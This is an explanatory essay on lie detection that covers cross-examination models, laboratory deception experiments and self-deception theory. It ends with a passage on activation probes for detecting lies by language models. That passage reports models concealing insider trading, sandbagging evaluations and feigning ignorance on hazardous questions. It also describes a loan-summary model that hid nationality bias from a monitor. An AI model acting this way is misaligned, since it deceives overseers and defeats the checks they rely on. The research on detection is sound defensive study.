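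The defense lawyers choose questions that make 85% of the concealers look evasive, but also 44% of the honest plaintiffs. Of the 154 plaintiffs who look evasive, 77 deserve to win and 77 deserve to lose. The court finds against all of them, since a plaintiff has to show that his case is more likely than not. It still decides 175 of the 302 cases correctly, but some of its mistakes now favor defendants instead of plaintiffs. Like Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, the lawyers have made their test produce as many of the rulings they want as it can while the court still goes along with its results.

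Verdicts are then worse overall because both sides search less for evidence. Plaintiffs search less because they are less likely to win with what they find, and defendants because they can rely on cross-examination instead.

| Procedure | Plaintiff finds the evidence | Defendant finds the evidence | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cross-examination | 86% | 50% | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 79% | 31% | 73.7% |
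| Cross-examination and redirect | 84% | 41% | 77.4% |

Redirect is a further round of questions from the plaintiff's own lawyer. A cross-examiner stops before the witness can explain an awkward answer, so the court can't tell a weak sign of concealment from a strong one. On redirect, the plaintiff's lawyer can ask the question that distinguishes them. Then only plaintiffs who show strong signs of concealment lose, and these are 5% of the honest plaintiffs and 55% of the concealers. About three in four of those who lose deserve to, compared with half under cross-examination alone.

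Fluet and Lanzi prove that the two lawyers together extract information as well as a neutral judge would by asking the same questions. This supports a proposal that the accused in sexual assault hearings at American colleges submit questions to a neutral examiner instead of cross-examining the accuser. In the model, a court without redirect would do better to ban cross-examination or let the judge ask the questions.

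Even with redirect, cross-examination doesn't always help. In a second example, the questions tend to raise suspicion more easily than they dispel it. Courts then reach the right verdict 76.0% of the time with both kinds of questioning, compared with 76.8% with neither. The plaintiff searches less than he would without cross-examination, and this loss outweighs what the court learns from the questions.

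Fluet and Lanzi note that there is little empirical evidence about how cross-examination works. The court in their model also knows exactly how often the questions trip up honest witnesses, and a real jury may not. If jurors took every evasive answer as proof of concealment, a lawyer skilled enough to make all 302 plaintiffs look evasive would win every case, and only 127 of the verdicts would be right.

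## Laboratory experiments on lies that may be caught

In a laboratory, experimenters know who is lying because they choose what information each sender receives. They can count how many lies receivers catch and how many honest senders they disbelieve. They can also change the chance of detection and see how senders respond. Outside the laboratory, a jury seldom finds out whether a witness lied, so nobody knows how often cross-examination misleads juries.

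### How well people spot lies unaided

Psychologists have mostly found that untrained people detect lies poorly. *How private is private information?* (Belot and van de Ven, 2016) cites evidence, including a review by Bond and DePaulo, that people beat chance by even 10 percentage points in few studies. If half of the statements are lies, people in most studies therefore judge fewer than 60% of them correctly.

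These studies may understate how well people can detect lies. Many of them instruct participants to lie or tell the truth, so some of the liars would never have chosen to lie. The observers usually can't ask questions, and often nobody has money at stake. *Promises and lies* repeats a warning from DePaulo and colleagues that poor detection is hard to interpret when participants have no incentives.

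Belot and van de Ven paid 310 people in Amsterdam to play a selling game face to face. Each seller drew a card from a deck of five red and five black cards and recommended "red" or "black" to a buyer, who couldn't see the card. The seller earned €20 if the buyer chose red, whatever the card's color. The buyer earned €20 for choosing the card's true color. Both sides knew these payoffs, so buyers knew that every seller wanted them to choose red.

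If even a few buyers are gullible or a few sellers always honest, the only equilibrium outcome is that all sellers say "red". In the experiment, sellers came close to this. Those with a red card almost always said "red", and those with a black card admitted it only 11% of the time.

Buyers who heard "red" chose red 62% of the time when the claim was true and 50% of the time when it was a lie. They therefore rejected half of the lies (q = 0.5) and 38% of the true claims (r = 0.38). With equal numbers of lies and true claims, they would have been right 56% of the time. An honest seller could still expect to earn 24% more than a liar, because buyers believed true claims more often.

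Suspicion this inaccurate deters very little lying by itself. Because q and r differ by 0.12, a fine on every disbelieved seller would have to be more than eight times the gain from lying to make honesty more profitable.

Some buyers also distrusted sellers who had no reason to lie. A recommendation of "black" cost the seller money if the buyer followed it, and nearly all such recommendations were true, yet buyers rejected 19% of them. Belot and van de Ven suggest that these buyers suspected a double bluff.

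In half of the rounds, buyers had 90 seconds to question the seller, in addition to the 10 seconds for the recommendation. The questions made no clear difference. The gap between the two buying rates was 10 points without questions and 9 with them when the product was a card, and 14 points either way when the sellers described holiday packages. Belot and van de Ven caution that their sample may have been too small to detect an effect. In an earlier study of a television game show, Belot and colleagues found that observers could partly tell true promises from false ones if the host had asked for the promise, but not if the contestant had volunteered it.

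Buyers did better when they felt sure, and the gap was about 19 points among the most confident quarter of choices. But no group of buyers stood out as skilled. The number of correct guesses varied between buyers about as much as it would if they all had the same ability, and doing well in the first ten rounds didn't predict doing well in the next ten.

Sellers were more consistent. Those who often sold red in one half of the experiment tended to do so in the other half too, even though they drew a new card in between. Some people apparently come across as more honest than others whatever they say, which fits Simon-Kerr's worry that courts reward witnesses for seeming honest.

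Instruments can pick up signs of lying that people miss. Wang, Spezio and Camerer measured senders' pupils in a game like the mechanic's, in which the sender knows a number and can exaggerate it. According to Belot and van de Ven, the pupils dilated more when the lie was larger, and receivers would have earned 16% to 21% more if they could have used the measurements to predict the true number.

Such a receiver would learn more than she would from a flag, because a signal that grows with the size of the lie also helps her work out the truth. In Balbuzanov's model, that extra knowledge would weaken deterrence. The 16% to 21% gain is also hypothetical, because senders might lie differently if they knew that a receiver would act on their pupil dilation.

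### Changing the chance of detection

A direct test of the theory has to vary the detection rate and hold everything else constant. Samad and Rentschler ran such a test with senders who could commit to a reporting policy, and did not find the extra lying that Min and Ederer predict. *Punishing liars* varies the rate for senders who choose freely what to say. Unlike in most of the models, the receiver in this experiment learns about the lie only after she has acted on it.

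The experiment had 436 students at a Spanish university. The sender saw three options, each with a payoff for him and a payoff for the receiver, and told the receiver which option would earn her the most. She saw no payoffs. If she accepted his recommendation, each earned their own payoff from that option. If she rejected it, a computer picked one of the other two at random.

Afterwards, the receiver saw all the payoffs with a probability of 100%, 50%, 25% or 10%, depending on the group. Everyone knew this probability in advance. If the receiver found that she had accepted a lie, she could cut the sender's earnings to €2 at no cost to herself. In a comparison group from an earlier study, the receiver always learned the truth but couldn't punish.

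Each sender chose a message in three scenarios, and the computer then used one of them. An honest recommendation always earned the sender €5 if the receiver accepted it. The tempting lie earned him €6 in the first two scenarios and €15 in the third. It cost the receiver €1 in the first scenario and €10 in the other two. (The percentages for detection rates below 100% are a recalculation from the paper's regression results.)

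| Detection rate | Honest: liar gains €1, receiver loses €1 | Honest: liar gains €1, receiver loses €10 | Honest: both amounts €10 | Honest on average | Messages accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, no punishment | 31% | 38% | 14% | 27% | 33% |
| 100% | 87% | 80% | 70% | 79% | 70% |
| 50% | 88% | 78% | 66% | 77% | 78% |
| 25% | 57% | 40% | 23% | 40% | 70% |
| 10% | 77% | 67% | 27% | 57% | 63% |

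Most senders remained dishonest when their lies were exposed but not punished. The threat of punishment made most of them honest, and lowering the detection rate from 100% to 50% made little difference. Oddly, honesty was lower at a 25% detection rate than at 10% in all three scenarios.

*Punishing liars* concludes that moderate monitoring works less well than either high or low monitoring. The evidence for this is thin. The 25% and 10% groups had only 30 senders each, and a simple test of the difference between them is significant only in the second scenario, and only narrowly. The three scenarios also don't confirm the result independently, because the same senders answered all of them. If the 25% group happened to contain a few more habitual liars, its honesty would be lower in all three.

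A rough calculation helps to show which results are surprising. Suppose a sender cares only about his average earnings and expects the receiver to accept 70% of messages and to punish every lie she discovers. He then earns more on average by being honest than by lying if the detection rate is above about 20% in the first two scenarios, or above about 60% in the third.

In the third scenario, honesty collapsed as detection fell, though somewhere between 50% and 25% instead of at 60%. Senders who disliked risk would behave this way. In the first two scenarios, about 70% of senders were still honest at a detection rate of 10%, even though lying had the higher expected payoff. The paper's claim that monitoring can be cut considerably without much loss of honesty therefore holds best when a lie is worth €1, and fails when it is worth €10.

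Senders also overestimated the receivers' willingness to punish. Across the four groups, receivers punished only seven of the 15 lies that they had accepted and then discovered, although punishing was free. If the sender in the calculation had known this, he would have lied in the third scenario at every detection rate, even 100%.

*Punishing liars* suggests that senders were honest at low detection rates because they dreaded being punished, apart from the money they would lose. It reaches this explanation by elimination. When detection was rare, senders didn't expect receivers to be more suspicious, and fewer senders said they had thought seriously about punishment (40% at the lowest rate, compared with 77% at the highest). The second finding is hard to reconcile with the explanation, because people who aren't thinking about punishment are unlikely to dread it.

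Receivers' trust hardly varied with the detection rate, but the honesty of the messages did (see the last two columns of the table). At a 25% detection rate, receivers accepted 70% of messages, of which only about 40% were likely to be true. Buyers in the theoretical models know how often senders lie at each detection rate, but these receivers played once and had no chance to learn it.

Earlier experiments on punishing liars had mixed results. According to *Punishing liars*, punishment tended to fail when it was expensive for the punisher or mild for the liar. In an experiment by Xiao, a third party could halve a sender's payoff at no cost to itself. Senders deceived less when receivers saw, before acting, whether the third party had punished the sender, but not when receivers were unaware of the punishment or the third party profited from it. Punishment that the receiver sees before acting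 works partly by signaling that the sender lied. This signal is less reliable when the third party profits, because it may punish senders whether or not they lied.

The prospect of exposure alone may influence some people more than others. *Are Proselfs More Deceptive and Hypocritical?* sorted participants by how much they cared about others' payoffs and varied whether the true total they held would be revealed later. Self-interested participants deceived more when it would not be revealed. Prosocial participants deceived less overall, and the prospect of exposure did not affect how much they deceived.

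### When honest senders can be punished too

The receivers in that experiment never mistook a true message for a lie. Fong and Wang (2023) allowed such false alarms in *Extreme (and non-extreme) punishments in sender-receiver games with judicial error*. 102 students in Taiwan played a version of Crawford and Sobel's model. The sender saw a number (1, 3 or 5) and reported one of those numbers. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 5 and earned most by matching the true number. In four rounds out of five, the sender earned most if the receiver's action was 2 above the true number. Standard theory predicts that the sender's reports convey no information in those rounds.

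The students played 30 rounds of this game and then 30 rounds in which the receiver, after acting, saw a signal of the true number and could pay to punish the sender. The signal was sometimes too low but never too high, so it exposed every exaggeration (q = 1). But it also made an honest report of 3 or 5 look like an exaggeration 20% of the time in some groups and 5% in another. Both sides knew the error rate.

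The penalties ranged from a mild one to the loss of everything the sender had earned, unless he correctly guessed the roll of a die. The table gives their costs in the experiment's currency. By comparison, a successful exaggeration gained the sender at most 53.

| Punishment | False alarm rate | Cost to receiver | Loss to sender | Apparent liars punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 4 | 18 | 25% |
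| Strong | 20% | 12 | 54 | 12% |
| Extreme | 20% | 300 | All earnings | 3% |
| Extreme | 5% | 300 | All earnings | 5% |

Receivers punished less often as the penalty grew. Fong and Wang take this as a sign that people worry more about punishing the innocent harshly than about letting liars off lightly. But harsher penalties also cost the receiver more, which could explain the pattern. Even when the false alarm rate fell from 20% to 5%, receivers rarely used the extreme penalty, so fear of a mistake was probably not their main reason for avoiding it.

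Senders lied in about half of the rounds with or without punishment. Only the combination of an extreme penalty and a 5% false alarm rate reduced lying, by about 7 percentage points.

The formula for the marketplace's fines, (q − r)L ≥ G, roughly fits this. The extreme penalty cost a sender about 1,300 on average, allowing for the chance of escape. If receivers impose it on 3% of apparent liars, the expected fine for each flag is about 39. With r = 0.2, lying then raises a sender's expected fine by about 31, less than the 53 he might gain. With r = 0.05 and a punishment rate of 5%, lying raises it by about 62, more than he might gain. However, those punishment rates come from about a dozen cases, and most of the increase from 31 to 62 comes from receivers punishing more often, not directly from the lower false alarm rate. Most senders who had been lying also kept lying.

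Receivers nevertheless made better decisions when they could punish. The correlation between the true number and the receiver's action rose from 0.33 to 0.46 because receivers followed the reports more closely, even though the reports were hardly more accurate. Without punishment, receivers most often responded to a report of 5 by choosing 3, as theory recommends when reports are worthless. With punishment available, they most often chose 4, which was closer to the average true number when senders reported 5.

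So a detector that doesn't make senders more honest can still help receivers if it stops them from being too suspicious. But everyone played the version with punishment second, after 30 rounds of practice, so some of the improvement may have come from experience. When asked which game they would rather play again, 71% of participants chose the one without punishment.

### Who should choose the evidence

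In Fong and Wang's experiment, the receiver got the signal too late to use it in her decision. But a job interviewer can test some, though rarely all, of an applicant's claims before deciding whether to hire him. She might choose the test herself or let the applicant choose what to demonstrate. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2018) compared these two arrangements in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, with 192 participants in Nottingham.

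The sender received two cards, each with a number from 1 to 9, and reported both numbers to the receiver. He could lie about either. The receiver then saw one of the cards and accepted or rejected the hand. A hand was good if its numbers added up to at least 11. The sender earned a point, worth £0.50, whenever the receiver accepted. The receiver earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one. The receiver chose which card to see in half of the sessions, and the sender chose in the other half.

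Earlier theoretical work by Glazer and Rubinstein implies that it needn't matter whether the sender or the receiver chooses which card to check. If the sender shows his higher card, the receiver should accept when it is a 7 or more, because seven of the 13 possible hands whose highest card is a 7 are good, compared with only three of the 11 whose highest card is a 6. If the receiver chooses, she can do equally well by checking the higher of the two reported numbers and accepting if it is true and at least 7. Both games have other equilibria that are worse for her.

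Senders misreported about 80% of their bad hands in both versions, nearly always as good ones. When senders chose the evidence, they showed their higher card 96% of the time and almost never lied about the card they showed. When receivers chose, they checked the card reported as higher only 65% of the time. They found a false number in about 30% of the hands that senders claimed were good, and when they found one, they nearly always rejected the hand. These figures imply that the receivers' checks exposed roughly 55% of the bad hands that senders passed off as good.

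When senders chose the evidence, less than 4% of such claims were visibly false. Yet receivers decided correctly about equally often, 77% of the time when the sender chose the evidence and 78% when the receiver did. Rejecting every hand would have been right 56% of the time. The sender's choice was itself informative, because a sender who shows a 5 probably has nothing better. The receiver can then reject the hand without catching the sender in a lie.

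Receivers didn't use this information fully. They accepted too many hands after seeing a 6 and rejected too many after seeing a 7, and their earnings fell significantly short of the 81% that the best equilibrium predicts. When they chose the card themselves, they were too trusting if they found nothing wrong, but this cost them little because their checks had already removed many bad hands. Some senders also made detection easier than necessary by exaggerating both numbers or admitting that the hand was bad.

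In a 2023 version of the paper, Burdea and colleagues added a game in which receivers saw neither card. Receivers earned significantly more with evidence than without it, and again it made no significant difference who chose the evidence. An interviewer therefore seems to lose little by letting applicants choose which skill to demonstrate, as long as she remembers that they chose their best one.

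### Lies that leave room for denial

In the Nottingham experiment, every sender knew that the receiver would see one of his two numbers. Senders who control the evidence can lie only about what the receiver won't see. *The Way People Lie in Markets* examines a similar choice in a game with several rounds, where senders could build a reputation. The uninformed side could discover some lies afterwards, but others remained deniable.

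Reputation led people to replace lies that could come to light with ones they could deny. The paper concludes that reputation has a limited ability to eliminate fraud when a deniable lie is available.

The dealer who supplies a taxi company shows why. He avoided lies that the company might detect because he didn't want to lose its business. But suppose he can gain just as much by saying that a worn gearbox "should last for years". If the gearbox fails, he can blame the drivers. The detection rate for that lie is close to zero, so he takes almost no risk by telling it, however much he values the company's business.

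A company that judged him by his exposed lies would see his record improve and might trust him more, even though he was misleading it as often as before. Getting better at detecting the lies it can already check wouldn't help. The company would do better to ask for statements it can check later, as Cooter and Emons proposed for expert witnesses. For example, it could ask him how many miles the gearbox had done.

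## Self-deception as a response to lie detection

The dealer who says that a worn gearbox "should last for years" is safest from detection if he believes it himself. From the 1970s onward, the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers argued that people deceive themselves partly for this reason. A liar who knows the truth may give himself away, but a person who believes a falsehood has nothing to hide. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011), the fullest statement of the idea, argues that self-deception evolved because it makes people better at deceiving others.

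### What the argument needs

Self-deception can help liars avoid detection only if lying produces cues that other people notice. Scientific American's *Lies We Tell Ourselves* quotes three from Trivers's book. Liars are nervous because they may be punished. They try to suppress the nervousness, which can make them seem rehearsed. Lying also takes mental effort, because a liar has to hold back the truth while telling a plausible story convincingly. Trivers thought that this effort was the most revealing cue among strangers.

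Self-deception helps a speaker avoid detection only if believing the falsehood removes the cues that detectors rely on. At best, the speaker then looks like an honest person, and detectors flag some honest people too. Suppose a detector flags conscious lies with probability q and sincere falsehoods with probability q′. Then q′ should be lower than q, but there is no reason to expect it to be lower than r, the false alarm rate.

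The protection also has to be worth more than it costs. An owner who has talked himself into thinking that his gearbox is sound won't repair it, and he may break down on the motorway. Let k be the cost of such bad decisions and L what a speaker loses when the detector flags him. Believing the falsehood is better than knowingly lying if

(q − q′)L > k.

In von Hippel and Trivers's account, natural selection has favored minds that deceive themselves when doing so tends to be advantageous. People don't work out the advantage before deceiving themselves, since anyone who did would know the truth.

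They also suggest that people who discover a falsehood punish a sincere speaker less than a liar, which would make L smaller for the sincere speaker. Perjury law is an extreme case, since a witness who has convinced herself of a falsehood has not committed perjury.

Believing a false claim does not protect a speaker when someone checks the facts. A parking receipt can disprove a witness's testimony just as easily when the witness believes it. The trade-off between q and k therefore arises only with detectors that examine the speaker, such as a juror watching a witness's face.

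### When better detection produces sincere falsehoods

Suppose the owner of a faulty car gains 5 by claiming that the gearbox is sound and loses 10 if the buyer's detector flags him. If he admits the fault, he neither gains nor loses anything. The detector flags 10% of people who believe what they are saying (q′ = 0.1). If the owner believed his own claim, he would lose 2 through bad decisions.

With q = 0.2, a conscious lie earns him 3 on average and a sincere falsehood earns him 2, so he does better to lie. With q = 0.4, the lie earns only 1, so he does better to believe his own claim. His chance of being caught therefore falls from 20% to 10% when the detector improves. If every owner of a faulty car were like him, the buyer would catch fewer false claims with the better detector.

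Owners probably differ in how much they lose by holding a false belief. The table is for 100 owners of faulty cars, assuming that this loss is spread evenly between 0 and 10 and that each owner ends up doing whatever leaves him best off.

| Detection rate for conscious lies, q | Conscious liars | Sincere but wrong | Admit the fault | False claims missed | Missed if nobody could self-deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
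| 0.1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.2 | 90 | 10 | 0 | 81 | 80 |
| 0.4 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 69 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 36 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 36 | 0 |

Better detection still helps the buyer here, but less than it would if owners couldn't deceive themselves. Once q passes 0.5, nobody lies knowingly, and a detector that looks for signs of lying can't identify the 40 owners who are sincerely wrong, although a gearbox inspection would.

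If the model is right, people should deceive themselves more when they face a listener who is good at catching lies. Some early evidence supports this. In one set of experiments, low-status participants unconsciously withheld information from themselves when they had a motive to deceive someone of higher status, but not when they had a motive to deceive an equal. High-status people may be better at detecting lies because they have access to more information. But they can also do more harm to a liar they catch, so the result could reflect a larger L instead of a higher q.

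### Overconfidence before an interview

In *Deception and Self-Deception* (2019), Schwardmann and van der Weele report the most detailed test of the hypothesis, an experiment in Munich. They gave 288 people an intelligence test in groups of four, then told half of the participants, the contestants, that they could later earn €15 by persuading "employers" face to face that they had done well. The other half, who would play the employers, had not yet heard about this.

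Everyone then estimated their chance of having scored in the top two of their group. They knew that no other participant would see the estimate, and the payment rule rewarded accuracy. Since half of the participants were in the top two, accurate estimates would have averaged 50%. The average was 57.8% among the future employers and 62.0% among the contestants. So people were overconfident even when they had been told of no reason to persuade anyone, and expecting to persuade someone added about 4 percentage points.

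That difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and it is not significant if one unusually pessimistic member of the comparison group is left out. But Schwardmann and van der Weele repeated this part of the experiment with 400 new participants and found a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%, with much stronger statistical support (p = 0.006).

They then tested whether confidence persuades. Before the interviews, the computer showed each contestant a colored ball. Contestants in the top two had a 75% chance of seeing a black ball and the others had a 25% chance, so a black ball was good news. Two contestants who had done equally well could therefore differ in confidence by luck. In the interview, each contestant said one sentence giving the chance that he or she was in the top two, and could not mention the ball. The employer watched for a few more seconds and later estimated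 that chance.

Among contestants whose employers had no special training, each extra point of privately held confidence raised the employer's estimate by 0.32 points. This figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.57. At that rate, the 4 points of extra confidence in the main experiment would have raised an employer's estimate by little more than 1 point.

The evidence closest to Trivers's idea comes from comparing contestants who stated the same number. Those who privately believed more in their success got higher ratings, by 0.29 points for each point of belief, apparently because employers picked up something in their manner that the number didn't convey. But contestants chose which number to state, so this comparison is less secure than one based only on the random draw of the ball.

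In a third of the sessions, employers first spent three minutes learning to spot signs of lying, such as fidgeting and fast breathing. Schwardmann and van der Weele expected real confidence to matter more with these employers, because bluffing would be harder. Instead, confidence had no detectable benefit, and the employers rated contestants who were in the top two about 14 points higher than the others. By chance, few contestants in these sessions saw a ball of the misleading color, which made performance and confidence hard to separate, and Schwardmann and van der Weele draw no conclusion from the result. The contestants didn't know about the training, so the sessions couldn't show whether people deceive themselves more when they expect better detection.

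The experiment gives little evidence of how large a cost people will bear for a persuasive belief. Under its payment rule, a contestant whose estimate was 12 points too high instead of 8 lost only about one cent on average, while the interview offered a chance to win €15. (An error of e costs €3 × e²/2 if the computer's random draws are spread evenly.)

Any contestant's gain was also a loss for the others, because each employer's four estimates had to add up to 200% and only the two contestants with the highest ratings could win. If all four had become equally overconfident, none would have gained an advantage, but all would have held less accurate beliefs.

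### Choosing what to find out

People can also acquire a useful belief by controlling what they learn. Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, paid people to write persuasively about a man called Mark. They asked some to make him seem likeable, some to make him seem unlikeable, and the rest to give their honest impression. Before writing, participants watched short videos of Mark and could stop whenever they liked. The videos progressed either from good behavior to bad or from bad to good.

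Participants who had to praise Mark stopped sooner if the good behavior came first. They ended up with a higher opinion of him, and other people found their essays more convincing. The pattern was similar for those who had to criticize him.

This belief protects a speaker differently from the owner's, because a participant who stopped early never saw the bad behavior, whereas the owner knew about the fault and had to stop being aware of it. The participant's essay therefore contained no conscious lie for anyone to detect. In Sobel's terms she might still deceive her readers, since they would end up further from the truth than if she had watched everything and reported it.

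Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found in *Strategically delusional* that participants who expected to persuade others were more likely to overestimate their own performance. When they could gather information about how they had done, they searched in a way that tended to produce good news. The resulting confidence made them more persuasive.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* describes a study that followed teenage boys and found that those who overrated their athletic ability became more popular, but those who overrated their intelligence did not. The researchers suggest that sport may have mattered more to these boys. That may be so, but almost any pattern will fit the hypothesis if researchers decide afterwards which kinds of overconfidence should help.

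### Is detection good enough to matter?

Liars have little reason to deceive themselves if other people are bad at spotting lies. In Belot and van de Ven's card game, buyers rejected lies only 12 percentage points more often than true claims. A seller who had convinced himself that a black card was red would at best have looked like an honest seller. With €20 at stake, that would have been worth €2.40 on average, so he would have benefited from self-deception only if its drawbacks mattered less to him than €2.40.

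Laboratory results may understate how well people detect lies elsewhere. Schwardmann and van der Weele point out that outside the laboratory people try to deceive spouses, recruiters and loan officers, who may know them well or have professional experience. Trivers argued that behavioral cues are hard to read in a stranger because the observer doesn't know how that person normally behaves. Human ancestors presumably lied mostly to people who knew them. This is a reasonable answer to the laboratory evidence, but it doesn't show that q was high enough in ancestral groups for the benefit of self-deception to outweigh the harm from false beliefs.

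The sellers in the card game had just looked at their cards and knew their color, so the low detection rate was for conscious lies. It is therefore less convincing to reply that people seem bad at catching liars because liars have become so good at deceiving themselves.

The size of k is even harder to establish. A person who hides the truth from himself can no longer use it, which seems a poor design if the truth was worth hiding from others. Some psychologists answer that self-deception may be temporary. Memory might keep the truth out of consciousness while a person is deceiving someone and make it available again afterwards. The owner would then sincerely praise his gearbox to the buyer, and remember its fault if the sale fell through. That would make k small, but the mind would have to be able to tell when the danger of detection had passed.

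### Other reasons for flattering beliefs

Most psychologists and economists have explained self-deception by how it benefits the person who holds the false belief. Flattering beliefs protect self-esteem, and hopeful ones reduce anxiety about the future. These benefits don't depend on anybody detecting lies.

The older accounts of overconfidence don't easily explain why people become more confident when they learn they will have to persuade someone, since a good opinion of oneself is just as pleasant without an interview. In their follow-up experiment, Schwardmann and van der Weele found suggestive evidence of a motive to persuade, but no evidence that participants wanted to avoid guilt about lying, to enjoy looking forward to success, or to appear consistent to the experimenter. However, the average participant was overconfident even when no interview was announced, so the older accounts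 may still explain much of everyday overconfidence.

Preparing to persuade can also change a belief without any tendency to hide the truth. Zhang and Rand (2025) make this objection in the title of their paper, *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception*. A person paid to praise Mark has good reason to stop watching once she has enough material for her essay. If she judges him by what she has seen without allowing for what she skipped, she will think too well of him. Her mistake makes her more persuasive, but that need not be why she made it. This explanation fits the videos better than the intelligence test, where contestants reported higher confidence without gathering any new information.

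Confidence may also persuade people who aren't looking for lies. Von Hippel and Trivers themselves list the general social advantages of confidence as a further benefit of thinking too well of oneself. If these advantages are the main benefit, people would still gain from self-deception if nobody could detect lies, and better lie detection wouldn't necessarily lead to more of it.

### Who deceives whom?

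Philosophers disagree about whether self-deception is literally possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception*, they have traditionally modeled it on deceiving another person, which means intentionally getting someone to believe a claim while knowing that it is false. A person who deceived themselves in this way would seem to have to believe and disbelieve the same claim, and to carry out a plan that can work only if they don't know about it.

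Von Hippel and Trivers reply that the mind isn't unified enough for this to be a contradiction. A person can have an unconscious memory that conflicts with a conscious one, or an automatic reaction that conflicts with a considered opinion. The person can then be sincere while still storing the truth unconsciously. However, if the unconscious knowledge still affected the person's behavior, a good enough observer might notice, and q′ would not fall all the way to the rate for honest people.

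Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist interviewed by Scientific American, objects to the term "self-deception" because, he argues, no part of a person deliberately fools another part. He also doubts that overconfidence benefits people in the long run, once others find out how good they really are. The objection to the term matters less for the trade-off between q and k, which requires only that a speaker believe something false and look sincere. The doubt about long-run benefits is more relevant, because a taxi company that checks its cars after buying them will eventually notice that a dealer is often wrong. It will then have the same reason to stop relying on his reports whether or not he believes them.

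## How often activation probes catch lies by language models

A taxi company can judge a dealer's sincerity only by his manner and his record, but the developer of a language model can also examine the model's internal workings. While the model writes, each layer of its network represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, called activations. An activation probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to distinguish lies from honest replies. The model is the sender, and the receiver is a developer or auditor deciding whether to believe it.

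### Building a probe

The best-known probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) describes the method.

1. Write pairs of examples in which the model's reply is the same factual statement, such as one beginning "The blue whale is the". In one example the instructions tell the model to pretend to be an honest person, and in the other a deceptive one.
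2. Run both through the model and record the activations at one layer for every token of the reply except the last five. The cut comes before the words that make the statement true or false.
3. Fit a logistic regression. This gives each activation a weight, chosen so that the weighted sum tends to be high under the deceptive instruction and low under the honest one.
4. To test a new reply, calculate the weighted sum for each token and take the average. This is the reply's score.

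The two replies in each training pair are identical and neither is a finished lie, so the probe can learn only how the instruction changes the activations. The method therefore works only if a similar pattern appears when a model deceives someone in a real exchange. It often did in the original tests, where the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tasks in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on an evaluation. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply, so guessing gives 0.5.

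A probe's performance can depend heavily on the wording of the instructions and the layer it reads. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and found that the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance. The layer explained only 3%, but they compared just three layers. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, used a similar method at two layers of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. On one set of lies, the probe had an AUROC of 0.94 at layer 40 but 0.11 at layer 20, where it ranked the honest reply as more suspicious about 89% of the time.

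### From scores to flags

Researchers need a threshold to turn the probe's scores into flags. They usually run the probe on the model's replies to ordinary requests and set the threshold so that 1% of them are flagged. This is meant to fix the false alarm rate, r, at 1%.

A probe can score lies higher than honest replies and still miss every lie if its threshold is too high. In the set of lies just mentioned, the model denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions that it could answer. At layer 40, the probe flagged none of the 139 lies. They mostly scored higher than the honest replies to the same kind of question, but all of them scored below the threshold, which was set on ordinary requests.

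The rate r also does not stay at 1% when the replies change. Another of Al Zami and colleagues' detectors, with the same kind of threshold, flagged 88% of these lies. It also flagged 95% of the honest replies in which the model denied knowing something. These denials made up only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies, and the detector flagged none of the others, so r was about 6% for the whole set. For a developer deciding whether to believe an "I don't know", the relevant r is 95%.

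A mistake in setting the threshold inflated the best-known result in this field. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies with a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that the released code had set the threshold using individual token scores instead of each reply's average score. When they corrected this, the detection rate on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73%.

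### When a false statement counts as a lie

To measure q, the detection rate, researchers need replies they know are lies. A false reply is a lie only if the model believes it is false, so mistakes don't count. Researchers can't observe beliefs directly, so they usually ask the same question when the model has no reason to lie and treat its answer as its belief.

In one dataset described in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), models told to lie failed to do so in 29% to 41% of cases, depending on their size. For example, a small model told to deceive still named the beaver when asked which mammal builds a lodge. If researchers labelled every reply from a model told to lie as a lie, a perfect detector would appear to miss about a third of the lies.

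The official answers used to label lies may also be wrong. Cooney and colleagues checked a dataset in which Llama 3.3 70B seemed to give false answers to avoid helping with something harmful. A second model disagreed with the official answer in 34% of the cases labelled as lies. They are unsure how much this affects published results.

Role-play is harder to classify. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a model playing a liar may just be following instructions in a story. A prompt can also change what the model believes, so a reply that contradicts its usual answer may be sincere.

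Smith and his co-authors at Google DeepMind care most about strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They doubt that many test cases qualify. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be acting on a learned reflex, like an opossum playing dead, rather than trying to make Alice believe something false.

They also discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It could have been hiding its bias on purpose or have just picked up a habit of harsher wording. Without knowing which, nobody can say whether a detector of strategic deception should flag the summaries.

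Researchers also disagree about whose beliefs determine whether a statement is a lie. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compares each statement with what the model says as an ordinary assistant. By that definition, a model lies if it says the Earth is flat while playing a flat-earther. Cooney and colleagues require the model to know at the time that it is lying, so they might count the same reply as honest. The definition alone can change a probe's measured q.

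### Lies on instruction and lies from training

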